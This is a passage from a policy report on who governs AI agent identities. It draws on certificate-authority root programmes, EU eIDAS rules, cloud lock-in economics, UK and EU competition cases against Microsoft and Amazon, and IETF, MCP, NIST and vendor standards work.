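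Browser makers have the final say when they want stricter rules. Staff at Sectigo, another authority, said on its podcast that browsers with their own lists can "just plain announce rules". Authorities can defeat a proposal inside the Forum, but they cannot stop a browser maker from imposing it through its root programme. Browser makers can also block proposals in the Forum, because each one needs the support of a majority of the browser makers voting. The Forum is therefore most useful for agreeing on common rules and a timetable.

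### Why the strictest list wins

Apple could impose its limit without a dominant browser. The security researcher Scott Helme put Safari's market share at about 18% at the time and judged this enough for Apple to force the change alone.

Suppose three browsers serve 65%, 20% and 15% of the toner retailer's visitors, and the retailer needs to reach at least 95% of them. It uses one certificate for everybody. The table shows what happens if one browser rejects that certificate.

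| Browser that rejects the certificate | Visitors the retailer can still reach |
|---|---|
| The browser with 65% | 35% |
| The browser with 20% | 80% |
| The browser with 15% | 85% |

Every result is below 95%, so each browser has a veto and the retailer must meet all three sets of rules. If the browsers allow certificates of up to 825, 398 and 200 days, the retailer's certificate can last no more than 200 days. More generally, if a site needs to reach a share *T* of its visitors, any browser with a share greater than 1 − *T* (5% in this example) has a veto.

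Any one browser can make the rules stricter for everyone, but loosening them takes all three, because a retailer needs its certificate to work in each. Even the smallest browser can cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days, and the largest cannot restore it to 825 unless the other two also accept the longer limit.

The result depends on how many visitors the site is willing to lose. If the retailer needed to reach only 80% of visitors, it could ignore either of the smaller browsers, but ignoring both would leave it with 65%. Few retailers would turn away 15% of their customers to avoid renewing a certificate more often.

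A browser's power to reject certificates is also limited, because many people would blame the browser and switch to another if its rules blocked thousands of popular sites. Apple's cap on certificate lifetimes was practical because authorities could comply by issuing certificates that expired sooner.

### The EU's attempt to add its own authorities

The EU has its own system for approving certificate authorities. Since 2014, EU law has provided for "qualified" website certificates, which identify the person or company behind a site. Browser makers did not have to accept them, so the EU proposed making acceptance mandatory. Supporters argued that this would reduce identity fraud and Europe's dependence on foreign technology companies.

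Opponents feared that governments would be able to put unsafe authorities on every browser's list. *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, from the Last Chance for eIDAS campaign against the plan, argues that a malicious authority approved by any member state could intercept traffic to any website. DigiNotar had shown that false certificates could be used this way, although they resulted from a break-in rather than a malicious authority. *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023), from the non-profit Internet Society, objects that browsers' existing requirements were in some respects stricter than the EU's.

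The requirement became law in 2024. Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024) requires browser makers to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity information in them. Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024) allows them to take precautions against a certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificate's integrity. The case against Entrust rested on years of poor compliance, with no break-in, so a similar case might not meet that standard.

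However, the detailed European Union rules that followed left browser makers with much of their control. Under these rules, browser makers remain free to decide how to authenticate web addresses and encrypt traffic. A browser could therefore secure the connection with a certificate from an authority on its own list and use the qualified certificate only to show who owns the site. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, had wanted the rules to state that issuers of some qualified certificates need not belong to a browser's root programme.

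Mozilla has accepted the display requirement and turned on qualified certificates by default in the desktop version of Firefox 153, as Keeler records in *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. The EU's detailed rules apply from January 6, 2027, according to *eIDAS*, a guide from the software firm iGrant.io. Dikshit (2025), in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, found that many arguments on both sides depended on how the law would be implemented, so the dispute could return if browser makers and the EU interpret the rules differently.

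For now, the EU can decide whose identity information browsers must display, while browser makers still largely decide which certificate authorities can secure a connection. Public law has therefore displaced only some of the platforms' rules in this area.

### What agent platforms could copy

Outsiders can check a good deal of what root programmes do. Anyone can search the public logs for certificates that exceed a 398-day limit, for example. When Google removed Entrust, outsiders could read the incident reports and decide whether they agreed. But some root programmes are more open than others. Ma and colleagues praised Mozilla for discussing its decisions in public, but could only guess why Apple had made some large changes to its list.

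Agent platforms have some of these features:

- **Public records:** The MCP Registry has a public list of tools, and anyone can look up the keys that agents use for Web Bot Auth. Entra's records of agents are in each customer's private directory.
- **Objective criteria:** A customer can easily check whether an agent in Entra has a sponsor. It is much harder to check Microsoft's rating of the agent's risk, or Cloudflare's judgement that an operator complies with its policy.
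- **Incident reports:** The MCP Registry handles appeals in public, while Apple's App Store publishes only totals.

The biggest gap is in incident reporting. If an identity provider is slow to cut off a disabled agent, a customer may find out only from its own logs or from outside testers such as ERNW. Certificate authorities have to explain many of their failures in public, leaving a record that root programmes, competitors and researchers can use.

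Some rules for certificate authorities could carry over to companies that issue agent identities. Under the Baseline Requirements, authorities must revoke certificates within 24 hours in certain circumstances. A similar rule could require identity providers to invalidate a disabled agent's tokens within, say, ten minutes. Independent testers could measure the delay without judging how any agent behaved.

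The strictest-list effect would depend on what the agent does. If three traffic filters protected 65%, 20% and 15% of toner retailers, an expenses agent that needs only one retailer could ignore the rules of any two filters, while a general shopping agent might need to satisfy all three. But the expenses agent must use the company's ledger, so the ledger firm can block it regardless of market share.

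This system is much harder to use as a model for rules about agents' conduct, because a certificate, like an agent's credential, confirms the holder's identity, not their conduct. A fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate from an authority that followed every rule.

If an identity provider barred agents from paying new suppliers without approval, an investigator checking compliance would need to see the payment, the company's list of suppliers and any approval the finance manager had given. Logging these publicly would expose the company's business to its competitors. Logging only cryptographic hashes of the records would protect the company's privacy and could show whether a record was later altered, but outsiders still could not tell whether the agent should have made the payment.

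## Lock-in and the cost of leaving

A company that deploys agents has more freedom than a certificate authority because it can, in principle, move its agents to another vendor. Whether it does depends largely on the expense. Lock-in means that a customer depends on a vendor because leaving costs more than staying. The fourth test for a de facto regulator and Premise 4 of the argument both depend on lock-in.

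### What a company would have to move

Suppose the manufacturing company now has 200 agents, uses Microsoft for their identities and hosting, and is thinking of moving them all to another vendor. It would face six kinds of cost. The amounts in this table are invented and add up to $3 million.

| Source of lock-in | What the company would have to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and logs | Create new identities, get relying parties to accept them and keep the old records usable | $400,000 |
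| Policies | Rewrite and test its rules in the new vendor's system | $300,000 |
| Integrations | Rebuild the agents' connections to its other systems | $1,300,000 |
| Bundled licences | Pay two vendors until the old contract ends | $400,000 |
| Data transfer | Pay the old cloud's exit fees | $50,000 |
| Staff skills | Train its engineers or hire new ones | $550,000 |

The company could easily copy an agent's name and owner into a new directory, but not the permissions that other firms have attached to the old identity. The ledger firm accepts the expenses agent because it recognises the issuer and the agent's identifier, and both would change in the move. Old logs are a smaller problem. The company could keep them, but an investigator tracing a fraud that began before the move would have to match each agent's old identifier with its new one.

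Some policies would move more easily than others. Amazon's Cedar rule language is open source, so another vendor could run rules written in it, although a company that switched would have to replace names such as "AgentCore::Gateway" that refer to Amazon's product. A Conditional Access rule that blocks high-risk agents would be harder to reproduce, because it relies on Microsoft's risk rating and another vendor's "high risk" might cover different agents.

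Bundles discourage customers from moving only some services to another provider. If the company had bought Agent 365 as part of Microsoft 365 E7 and then moved its agents elsewhere, it would keep paying for Agent 365 until it changed the whole licence.

### How much a customer will tolerate

A customer will tolerate an unwelcome rule as long as the rule costs it less than moving would. Moving is mostly a single expense, while a rule costs something every year, so the customer has to convert the yearly costs into today's money. It does this by discounting, which gives less weight to money it will spend later. The customer stays if:

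```
c × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r  <  M
```

Here *c* is the rule's cost per year, *r* is the discount rate, *n* is the number of years the customer looks ahead and *M* is the cost of moving. The formula assumes that the customer bears each year's cost at the end of the year.

If the manufacturing company looks five years ahead and uses a discount rate of 8%, the fraction is about 3.99. Dividing $3 million by this gives about $751,000, so the company will tolerate a rule that costs it up to that much a year. In today's money, the first year's $751,000 is worth about $695,000 and the fifth year's about $511,000, and the five amounts add up to the $3 million it would spend on moving.

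Suppose the vendor requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes to a new supplier, and each approval takes $10 of an employee's time. The company would put up with about 75,000 approvals a year before it left. A company of this size might make only a few thousand such payments a year, so the vendor could impose the rule with little risk of losing it as a customer.

A customer that plans further ahead will tolerate less before leaving, because it has more years in which to recover the cost of moving. Over ten years, the most expensive rule it would tolerate falls to about $447,000 a year. A finance director who insists on recovering the cost within two years would tolerate a rule costing almost $1.7 million a year.

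A vendor's rule gives a company reason to leave only to the extent that it costs more than the new vendor's rules would. If the new vendor had a similar rule that cost the company $300,000 a year, the company would stay until its present vendor's rule cost more than about $1.05 million. A ban that every provider adopts is hard to escape because switching vendors would not remove its cost.

The model also implies a limit on the vendor's power, because a general rule applies even to customers that could leave cheaply. If a rule costs each customer $200,000 a year, those that can move for less than about $800,000 have a reason to go. The vendor must therefore consider its least dependent customers as well as its most dependent ones, unless it exempts the least dependent from the rule. It must also consider prospective customers, which can choose another vendor without paying to switch.

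Companies rarely make this calculation precisely. They may overestimate the cost of moving because a failed move would be embarrassing, or underestimate it because nobody has listed all the connections an agent uses.

### The UK's cloud investigation

Competition authorities have collected the best public evidence on the cost of leaving, although most of it covers cloud services in general. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts the worldwide cloud market shares at about 28% for AWS, 21% for Microsoft Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. In Europe, major American providers held 65% of the market in 2024 and European providers held 15%. These shares show how many customers a vendor's rule could reach, but not how hard it would be for them to leave.

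In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom began studying the cloud market in October 2022. A year later it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which appointed an inquiry group. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the group issued provisional findings in January 2025 and a final decision on July 31, 2025. The group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on their conduct.

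The final report identified most of the costs in the table above. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, summarises its main concerns:

- Cloud providers' features and interfaces differ, so customers find it hard to compare, combine or replace them.
- Businesses have trained their staff to use one provider's system.
- Providers charge egress fees, which customers pay to move data out.
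- Microsoft, AWS and Google sell many connected services alongside their clouds.

The CMA also found that Microsoft charged more for its software when customers ran it on AWS or Google Cloud than when they ran it on Azure. A customer that left Azure but kept the software could therefore pay more for it every year, on top of the cost of moving.

OVHcloud, a French competitor, told the CMA that technical differences were "the most important obstacle to switching or multi-cloud". OVHcloud would gain from rules that helped customers move, but its claim is plausible because rebuilding connections takes months of skilled work, while a customer can look up a transfer fee in a price list.

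The inquiry ended before Microsoft and Amazon had fully released their main identity and policy products for agents, so its findings do not cover those products directly. The findings on integrations and staff skills can reasonably be extended to them, because agents use the same cloud services as other software. There is less evidence on the cost of moving identities and policies.

### Voluntary commitments

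The CMA's board did not follow the inquiry group's recommendation. On March 31, 2026, it accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. The CMA's chair, a former Amazon executive, took no part in the decision.

AWS and Microsoft promised to reduce or remove egress fees. They also promised to offer direct connections between their data centres, and to Google's, and to set up a process for businesses to request tools that work across clouds. They will adopt standards that let AI agents connect to their cloud products. The CMA planned to review progress after six months.

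A standard connection would make an agent's links to its tools easier to rebuild, but the ledger firm would still not have to recognise the agent's new identity. Neither company promised to make agent identities or policies portable.

The commitments are not binding. Kirkwood reports that The Balanced Economy, a non-profit group, considers such promises "overly general and difficult to enforce". The CMA replies that they solve the most urgent problems quickly. Its point about speed is fair, because Ofcom had begun its study more than three years earlier. However, several commitments repeat what the companies must already do in the EU. The EU's Data Act will abolish switching fees from 2027 and forbids technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. Large cloud providers have already cut their fees in response.

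### The Microsoft business software case

The CMA's second case is more directly relevant to agents because it covers Microsoft's identity products. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*, a law firm's analysis, lists five groups of products that the CMA included when it opened the investigation on May 14, 2026:

- Office applications and related services, such as Exchange, Teams and SharePoint
- Windows for PCs
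- Windows Server
- the SQL Server database
- security software, including Entra, Intune and Defender

The CMA is considering how far to include Copilot and Microsoft's other AI products. It may treat all five groups as a single "ecosystem", because customers use the products together.

This approach fits how lock-in works in practice. If Entra were the only product involved, the manufacturing company could probably find another identity provider for its employees and agents. But its files are in SharePoint, its laptops run Windows, and Intune checks those laptops before Entra admits them. Each connection adds to the cost of replacing any one product.

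According to Macfarlanes, the CMA's early evidence suggested that Microsoft had for years held more than 70% of the market for several of its products. The CMA also has evidence of significant switching costs and has commissioned interviews to learn more. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) explains that the interviews cover what alternatives customers have and whether they could switch to them. This matters because a high market share could mean that customers feel unable to leave or simply that they like the product.

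On October 16 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. It is concerned that Microsoft makes switching too difficult for customers (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). According to the CMA's figures, more than a million British businesses and public bodies use Microsoft's business software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

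The designation would cover five digital activities. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) adds that the CMA may do further work on cloud licensing, compatibility with other products, AI features and security software. The CMA published responses to its proposal on December 2 and must decide by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

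If the CMA designates Microsoft, it can impose conduct requirements without first proving that Microsoft broke competition law. It could, for example, require Microsoft to give other companies' identity products the same access to Windows and Office that Entra has. But the CMA is supposed to act proportionately, and it has so far used these powers cautiously.

### The EU designates AWS and Azure

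The EU went further on December 8, 2026, when the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on large digital platforms. AWS and Azure are the first cloud services to fall under the law.

A service usually qualifies under the DMA if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough and has held its position for three years. AWS and Azure did not meet these thresholds. Kirkwood notes that cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead used its power to designate a company after an investigation.

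The European Commission opened that investigation in November 2025. Seven months later, its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) provisionally found that both companies benefited from lock-in and high switching costs, and that their AI tools and partnerships were a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. This suggests that lock-in could grow if a company chooses Azure for its AI tools and then builds agents there, because each agent would make leaving harder.

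The final decision confirmed most of this. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* concludes that businesses depend strongly on the two companies' products and that "proprietary technical features in particular" make switching difficult. It adds that the companies have led the market for nearly two decades and that their large investments in AI strengthen their position.

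Amazon and Microsoft have six months, until about June 8, 2027, to comply. Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly apply to cloud services:

- **Article 6(6):** A gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between the software and services they reach through its platform.
- **Article 6(9):** A gatekeeper must let users move their data continuously and in real time.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

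The first duty might help a company that runs its agents on Azure but wants another vendor's identity or policy product. The second could help it export its logs. Under either duty, relying parties would still have to accept the new issuer before an exported record could work as an identity. It is also unclear how far the designation reaches Entra. The Commission designated Azure, and Macfarlanes point out that the DMA does not list business software among the services it covers. The UK's case may therefore affect agent identities more directly than the EU's.

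Both duties deal with leaving or combining services, and neither lets the Commission review a vendor's rule about what agents may do. If Microsoft required approval for every new supplier, the DMA would mainly make it easier for customers to avoid the rule by moving to another provider.

Amazon said it would challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growth (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Microsoft's complaint has some merit, because Google's worldwide share is two-thirds of Azure's, and a company whose agents have Google identities may find it just as hard to leave. But the DMA is meant for services that are important gateways for many businesses, and the Commission found that AWS and Azure were the two largest cloud services in the EU.

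The Commission has doubts about how well the DMA fits cloud computing. It is still conducting a third investigation into whether the law can deal effectively with unfair practices in that sector, and few of the law's other articles were written with the cloud in mind.

### The outage of November 2026

A few weeks before the designation, an outage reminded Microsoft's customers how much they depend on it. From 16:20 UTC on November 12 until 16:10 the next day, many people could not use their email or other Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft declared the incident over early on November 14, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. The number of people affected is unknown but could be as high as 450 million, according to The New Indian Express' *Microsoft outage means no incessant email chimes or message pings* (2026).

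The cause was a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was exposed when maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and an automatic system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers were down in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

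The defect had been there since July, so undoing recent updates did not help. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft began installing a fix about 15 hours after recognising the problem.

Sign-in does not seem to have failed during the outage. Microsoft's list of 14 affected services does not include Entra, although its wording leaves room for others. *Overreliance on digital ID platforms can disrupt supply chains* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData nevertheless treated the outage as a warning about relying on centralised identity systems. An incident on October 8, 2025 would have been a better example, because Microsoft warned then that some users might be unable to sign in through Entra or receive multifactor authentication messages, according to the notice reproduced in BornCity's *Microsoft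 365* (2025).

At the manufacturing company, the November outage could have stopped an expenses agent that received invoices by email, even though the agent's credential was valid. A different identity provider would not have helped. Microsoft also listed Intune and Defender as affected, so the company might have had trouble managing the laptops its employees use to run other agents.

Dependence of this kind is different from lock-in, because a company can rely completely on a supplier and still be able to replace it within a month. The outage shows how much work stops when Microsoft's email goes down, but not what moving to another supplier would cost.

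The risk of outages fits into the switching model as an extra cost of staying. If the company expected to lose $200,000 in an outage every two years, that would add about $100,000 a year, well below its limit of $751,000. This figure overstates the reason to leave, because another vendor would have outages too.

### Signs that leaving is getting easier

Several developments weaken Premise 4. Falling exit fees are the easiest to verify, but they may not change much. In the invented example, abolishing the $50,000 fee would lower the company's limit from $751,000 to about $739,000 a year. Fees would matter more to a company with few agents and huge amounts of stored data, such as video.

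The company could save more on integrations. If open protocols halved its $1.3 million bill for rebuilding connections, it would tolerate a rule only up to a cost of about $589,000 a year.

Using several clouds helps in some ways but is easy to overrate. A company that runs its expenses agent on Azure and its forecasting agent on AWS would still have to rebuild the expenses agent to move it, and may be locked in to both vendors. But it already has engineers who know both systems, so it would avoid the $550,000 training cost, which would lower its limit to about $614,000.

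A company with a second cloud can also leave its old agents where they are and build new ones under the other vendor's rules, without paying to move anything. This option could be particularly valuable now, because companies are adding agents quickly and most of the agents they will eventually use may not exist yet. A vendor that imposed an unpopular rule might keep the agents it already hosts but lose much of its future business. This protection weakens as a company settles on one system, or if its new agents need constant access to data held by the old vendor.

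Cross-cloud identity products such as Agent 365 could also make it easier to leave a cloud provider. If the expenses agent had an Entra identity that the ledger firm accepted, the company could move the agent from Azure to AWS and perhaps keep that identity. The company would then depend less on Azure but just as much on Entra.

### Would a neutral identity provider help?

The company could instead keep its agents' identities and policies with an independent identity provider such as Okta and rent computing power from any cloud. Such a provider has less reason than Microsoft or Amazon to favour one cloud, although it also wants to keep its customers.

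In the invented example, identities and policies account for $700,000 of the $3 million cost of leaving the cloud. If the company moved them to a neutral provider, leaving the cloud would cost $2.3 million, and the company would tolerate cloud rules that cost it up to about $576,000 a year. But leaving the identity provider would cost $700,000, so the company would tolerate up to about $175,000 a year from that provider's rules. The two limits add up to the original $751,000.

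A neutral identity provider takes over part of the cloud company's lock-in, so the lock-in is split between two vendors. This still helps the customer, because neither vendor can impose as burdensome a rule as the cloud company could when it held both roles. The cloud company also can no longer use its control of identities to keep the customer's other business.

The neutral provider might gain more influence than these figures show. If it issued identities for agents on three clouds, a single rule would apply on all three, and a customer could not avoid it by moving an agent from one to another. Replacing the provider would also cost more with each cloud and relying party that used its credentials.

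To remove this part of the lock-in, the company would need identities that it could take to another vendor. Web Bot Auth provides a version of this because an operator publishes its keys on its own website. If the operator changes its cloud provider, it can keep the same web address and publish new keys there. The ledger firm would need to accept a similar identifier, controlled by the manufacturing company, whichever vendor issued the token. The company would still have to move its integrations and retrain its staff, but it would not have to ask every relying party to recognise its agents again.

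## Standards bodies and vendor-made protocols

If the manufacturing company wanted identities it could carry from one vendor to another, every vendor and relying party would need to understand the same format. Standards bodies exist to agree on such formats, and open standards are a common answer to worries about lock-in. However, people use the word "standard" for three different things:

- A **de facto standard** is a protocol that many organisations use, whether or not they had a say in it. The company that wrote it can often change it alone.
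- An **agreed standard** has the approval of a technical body whose process outsiders can join. Companies may still ignore it.
- A **binding standard** is one that a law, a regulator or a purchasing contract requires.

A protocol often starts as one company's product, becomes a de facto standard as others copy it, and then goes to a technical body for agreement. A government or a large customer may later make it binding. A protocol can skip a stage, for instance if a hospital's purchasing contract names a vendor's protocol that no technical body has reviewed. The order matters because a protocol gets harder to change as more software relies on it.

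### Web Bot Auth at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the internet's main technical standards body, and anyone can join its mailing lists or submit a proposal. A proposal usually goes through four steps:

1. Somebody submits an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless the authors renew it.
2. A working group adopts the draft and takes control of the text.
3. The group settles most objections and sends the draft to the IETF's steering group.
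4. The steering group approves the draft, and the IETF publishes it.

Web Bot Auth, which agents use to sign their requests to websites, reached the second step on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It was already a de facto standard, and Visa was among the companies building on it.

The Web Bot Auth proposal came from Cloudflare. Meunier, a Cloudflare employee, announced two early drafts on an IETF mailing list, with a live demonstration and public code, before any working group existed. A founding session followed in Madrid in July 2025. IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* lists presentations from Cloudflare, Vercel, Google, OpenAI and the BBC, among others, but none from an archive or a consumer group. Bots made 23% of the requests to the BBC's website, and the BBC wanted to know who sent each bot and for what purpose, partly to enforce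 its licences.

The IETF approved the working group's charter that October. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter covers search crawlers, web archives and AI agents that act for end users. The group may not authenticate the person behind an agent, assign reputations to bots or define a vocabulary for their intentions, so part of what the BBC wanted fell outside its work. The charter set deadlines of April 2026 for sending two kinds of technical standard to the steering group and August for sending practical guidance.

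The plan met objections within two weeks. At a meeting in Montréal on November 4, several participants asked the group to define the problem before it discussed solutions, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. Daniel Gillmor cited a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop could show it a different price. He also feared that the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

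Meunier conceded that "we did jump to a solution", but said he and his colleagues also wanted bots to get fair access to the internet. The chairs skipped the detailed proposals that day, and one chair, David Schinazi, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

The agenda in IETF's *Web Bot Auth WG Virtual Interim* (2026) shows that the group was still discussing use cases and competing designs in April 2026, when the technical standards were due. By early September, it had not attached a document to any of its three deadlines. The delay gave critics time to be heard, but it also gave companies more time to deploy a version that the IETF had not agreed on.

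Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the adopted draft. A companion IETF draft on information about bots has authors from Cloudflare and Amazon, which is trying to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store. The main rival proposal is the anonymous system from Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Barnes, a Cisco employee.

Early deployment has influenced the draft but has not stopped it from changing. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that some agents still use an older format to tell a website where to find their keys. Websites may accept the older format, but agents that follow the draft must send the new one. The September version, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires every signed request to include the address of the agent's keys, which was previously optional.

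### The open-web critique

Noble's *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026) makes the broadest public case against this work. Noble wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court.

The EFF article accepts that AI bots can overload websites and calls protecting sites from aggressive ones "a positive goal". But it objects that signatures would make it easier for sites to block anyone they choose, including competitors, dissidents and people who have not paid. Sites that admitted only bots on a preapproved list could charge for a place on it, which journalists, archivists and new companies might be unable to afford. The article also says that some companies are trying to build their business models into internet standards.

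Noble also criticises a second IETF group, which is designing a way for publishers to signal that they do not want AI companies to use their pages. In some jurisdictions these signals could become legally binding, and a technical group would then have decided part of what the law requires in practice.

Participants in the Web Bot Auth group had already argued over much of this in Montréal. Mark Nottingham, who had introduced the subject for Cloudflare at the founding session, saw advantages in identifying bots but acknowledged a risk of centralisation as established bots built up reputations. Meunier and Major wrote their August draft after Noble's article, but not in reply to it. In their design, an agent's operator chooses whether to sign requests, and each site chooses how to treat signed and unsigned ones. They say a signature does not show who operates an agent or whether it is benign,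 and leave the site to judge both.

The choice not to sign is of little use if most sites block unsigned traffic. At present, a site that admits only approved bots has to keep track of changing network addresses. Signatures would make a list of approved bots easy to maintain, so Noble's concern is reasonable. But sites can already block unknown bots, and a small archive that rents cloud servers may be blocked because it shares an address with somebody else's abusive bot. A signature would let a sympathetic site recognise the archive.

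The balance between these effects depends on how sites treat unsigned requests. Researchers could measure this treatment before and after a site adopts Web Bot Auth, but neither Noble nor the draft gives such figures.

### MCP and A2A

Anthropic created MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Google created A2A, which connects agents to one another. Both projects are now at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. The move makes it harder for either company to change its protocol alone, although a company can keep much of its influence if its employees do most of the work on the protocol.

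The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own working groups, and its *Agents Charter* gives one of them the job of deciding which problems in connecting to agents need a change to the protocol. The charter says developers currently handle tasks such as delegation through "ad hoc conventions".

Both protocols rely on older agreed standards, including the IETF's OAuth. An individual draft submitted to the IETF points out that neither protocol provides a way to find agents across companies or to verify a whole chain of delegation.

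Some engineers want the IETF to fill these gaps. One proposed charter, which Raggett summarised on a web standards mailing list, would have used A2A as the starting point for an IETF protocol. In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group for agent communication. The presenters came from Nokia, Huawei, China Mobile, Alibaba and Cisco. The table shows some of the non-binding votes from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

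| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people wanted a working group, but not with the proposed scope. About 71% of those who answered were willing to write or review drafts, but only 38% were willing to implement the result. The 38% may understate the interest, because people who attend these meetings do not always decide what their employers build. Even so, an agreed standard that few companies implement will not displace a de facto one.

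Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the developers of MCP and A2A to rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer. The chairs acknowledged that an IETF group could coordinate with the two projects but not direct them. According to IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, several of the proposal's supporters had been working closely with the open-source projects to learn what they needed, and someone from MCP had suggested a change to the proposed charter.

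Another speaker, Naveed Ihsanullah, asked who would remain responsible for an agent after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. The proposal left identity to other IETF groups, but he pointed out that they deal with temporary credentials, not lasting ownership. Microsoft already addresses this for its own customers by requiring every agent identity in Entra to have a sponsor. When a standards body leaves a gap like this, a vendor's rule can become normal practice before anyone has debated it.

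### Okta's grant and the OpenID Foundation

Okta's Cross App Access, which puts a company's identity provider between two applications, has also reached customers before its specification is finished. The specification, called the identity assertion grant, was on the programme of the IETF's OAuth group in July 2026 (IETF, *oauth*, 2026). Staff at Okta's competitor Ping Identity helped write it, so the grant is less likely to work only with Okta.

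The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard that adds proof of a user's identity to OAuth. When the finance manager signs in, that proof can be the identity assertion that the agent later exchanges for a grant. The Foundation also published South's advice to manage agents' permissions through a central identity provider. There are sound security reasons for this advice, but it also increases demand for Okta's and Microsoft's products.

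The benefit of an agreed grant to the manufacturing company depends on how many vendors implement it. If Okta, Ping and Microsoft all did, the ledger firm could use the same software to check grants from any of them. The company could change identity providers without asking the ledger firm to build a new connection, though it would still have to ask the firm to trust the new provider and recognise the agent's new identifier.

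### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has no power to make companies follow its advice on agents. On February 5, 2026, it released a concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked for comments by April 2 on which standards and technologies organisations were already using, how to audit what agents do, and how to limit the damage when misleading text changes an agent's behaviour.

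NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 talk by one of the paper's authors, describes the resulting demonstration project as still "planned". The number of responses shows strong interest, but not who sent them or whose suggestions NIST will accept.

The paper is part of a wider effort that includes the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched early in 2026 to support "industry-led technical standards and open protocols", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). NIST also asked for information on how to secure agents and announced sessions on barriers to adopting AI in finance, health care and education.

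Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Suppose NIST recommends a separate identity for every agent, and bank supervisors start to ask whether banks' suppliers follow the recommendation. The ledger firm, which sells to several banks, stops accepting shared API keys. The manufacturing company must then give its expenses agent its own identity, although no law requires this and NIST has never dealt with the company. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence supervisors and purchasing standards in this way, especially in regulated industries.

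Guidance based on existing products can strengthen the vendors that already sell them. If NIST recommended a named sponsor for every agent, it would make Microsoft's design the model for other vendors, even without naming any company. Microsoft's customers would already comply. Okta could make its optional owners mandatory, while Amazon would have to add a field for a responsible person to its directory.

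The same process can constrain vendors if the guidance sets a target that their products do not yet meet. If NIST recommended that a disabled agent lose all access within ten minutes, for example, Microsoft would be under pressure to revoke access faster. Customers could quote the recommendation in contract negotiations, and a smaller vendor that met it could advertise that it did.

The questions in the concept paper allow for either outcome. Asking what organisations already use is a practical way to avoid advice that nobody can follow, but the answers will favour established products. Pillsbury tells its clients that those who engage early "may help shape practical standards before they influence procurement requirements". Pillsbury sells help with commenting on such papers, but its advice is probably right. Large vendors can spare staff for this work more easily than small customers can.

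### The Blueprint Alliance

Vendors can also agree on common practices without a standards body. In September 2026 Okta announced the Blueprint Alliance, whose founding members include AWS, Salesforce, the security company CrowdStrike and the workplace software company ServiceNow. Gayton (2026), in *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance*, reports that the members want their security controls and risk signals to work across different companies' agent systems. The account relies on an interview with an Okta executive at Okta's own conference, so it describes the group's aims rather than its achievements.

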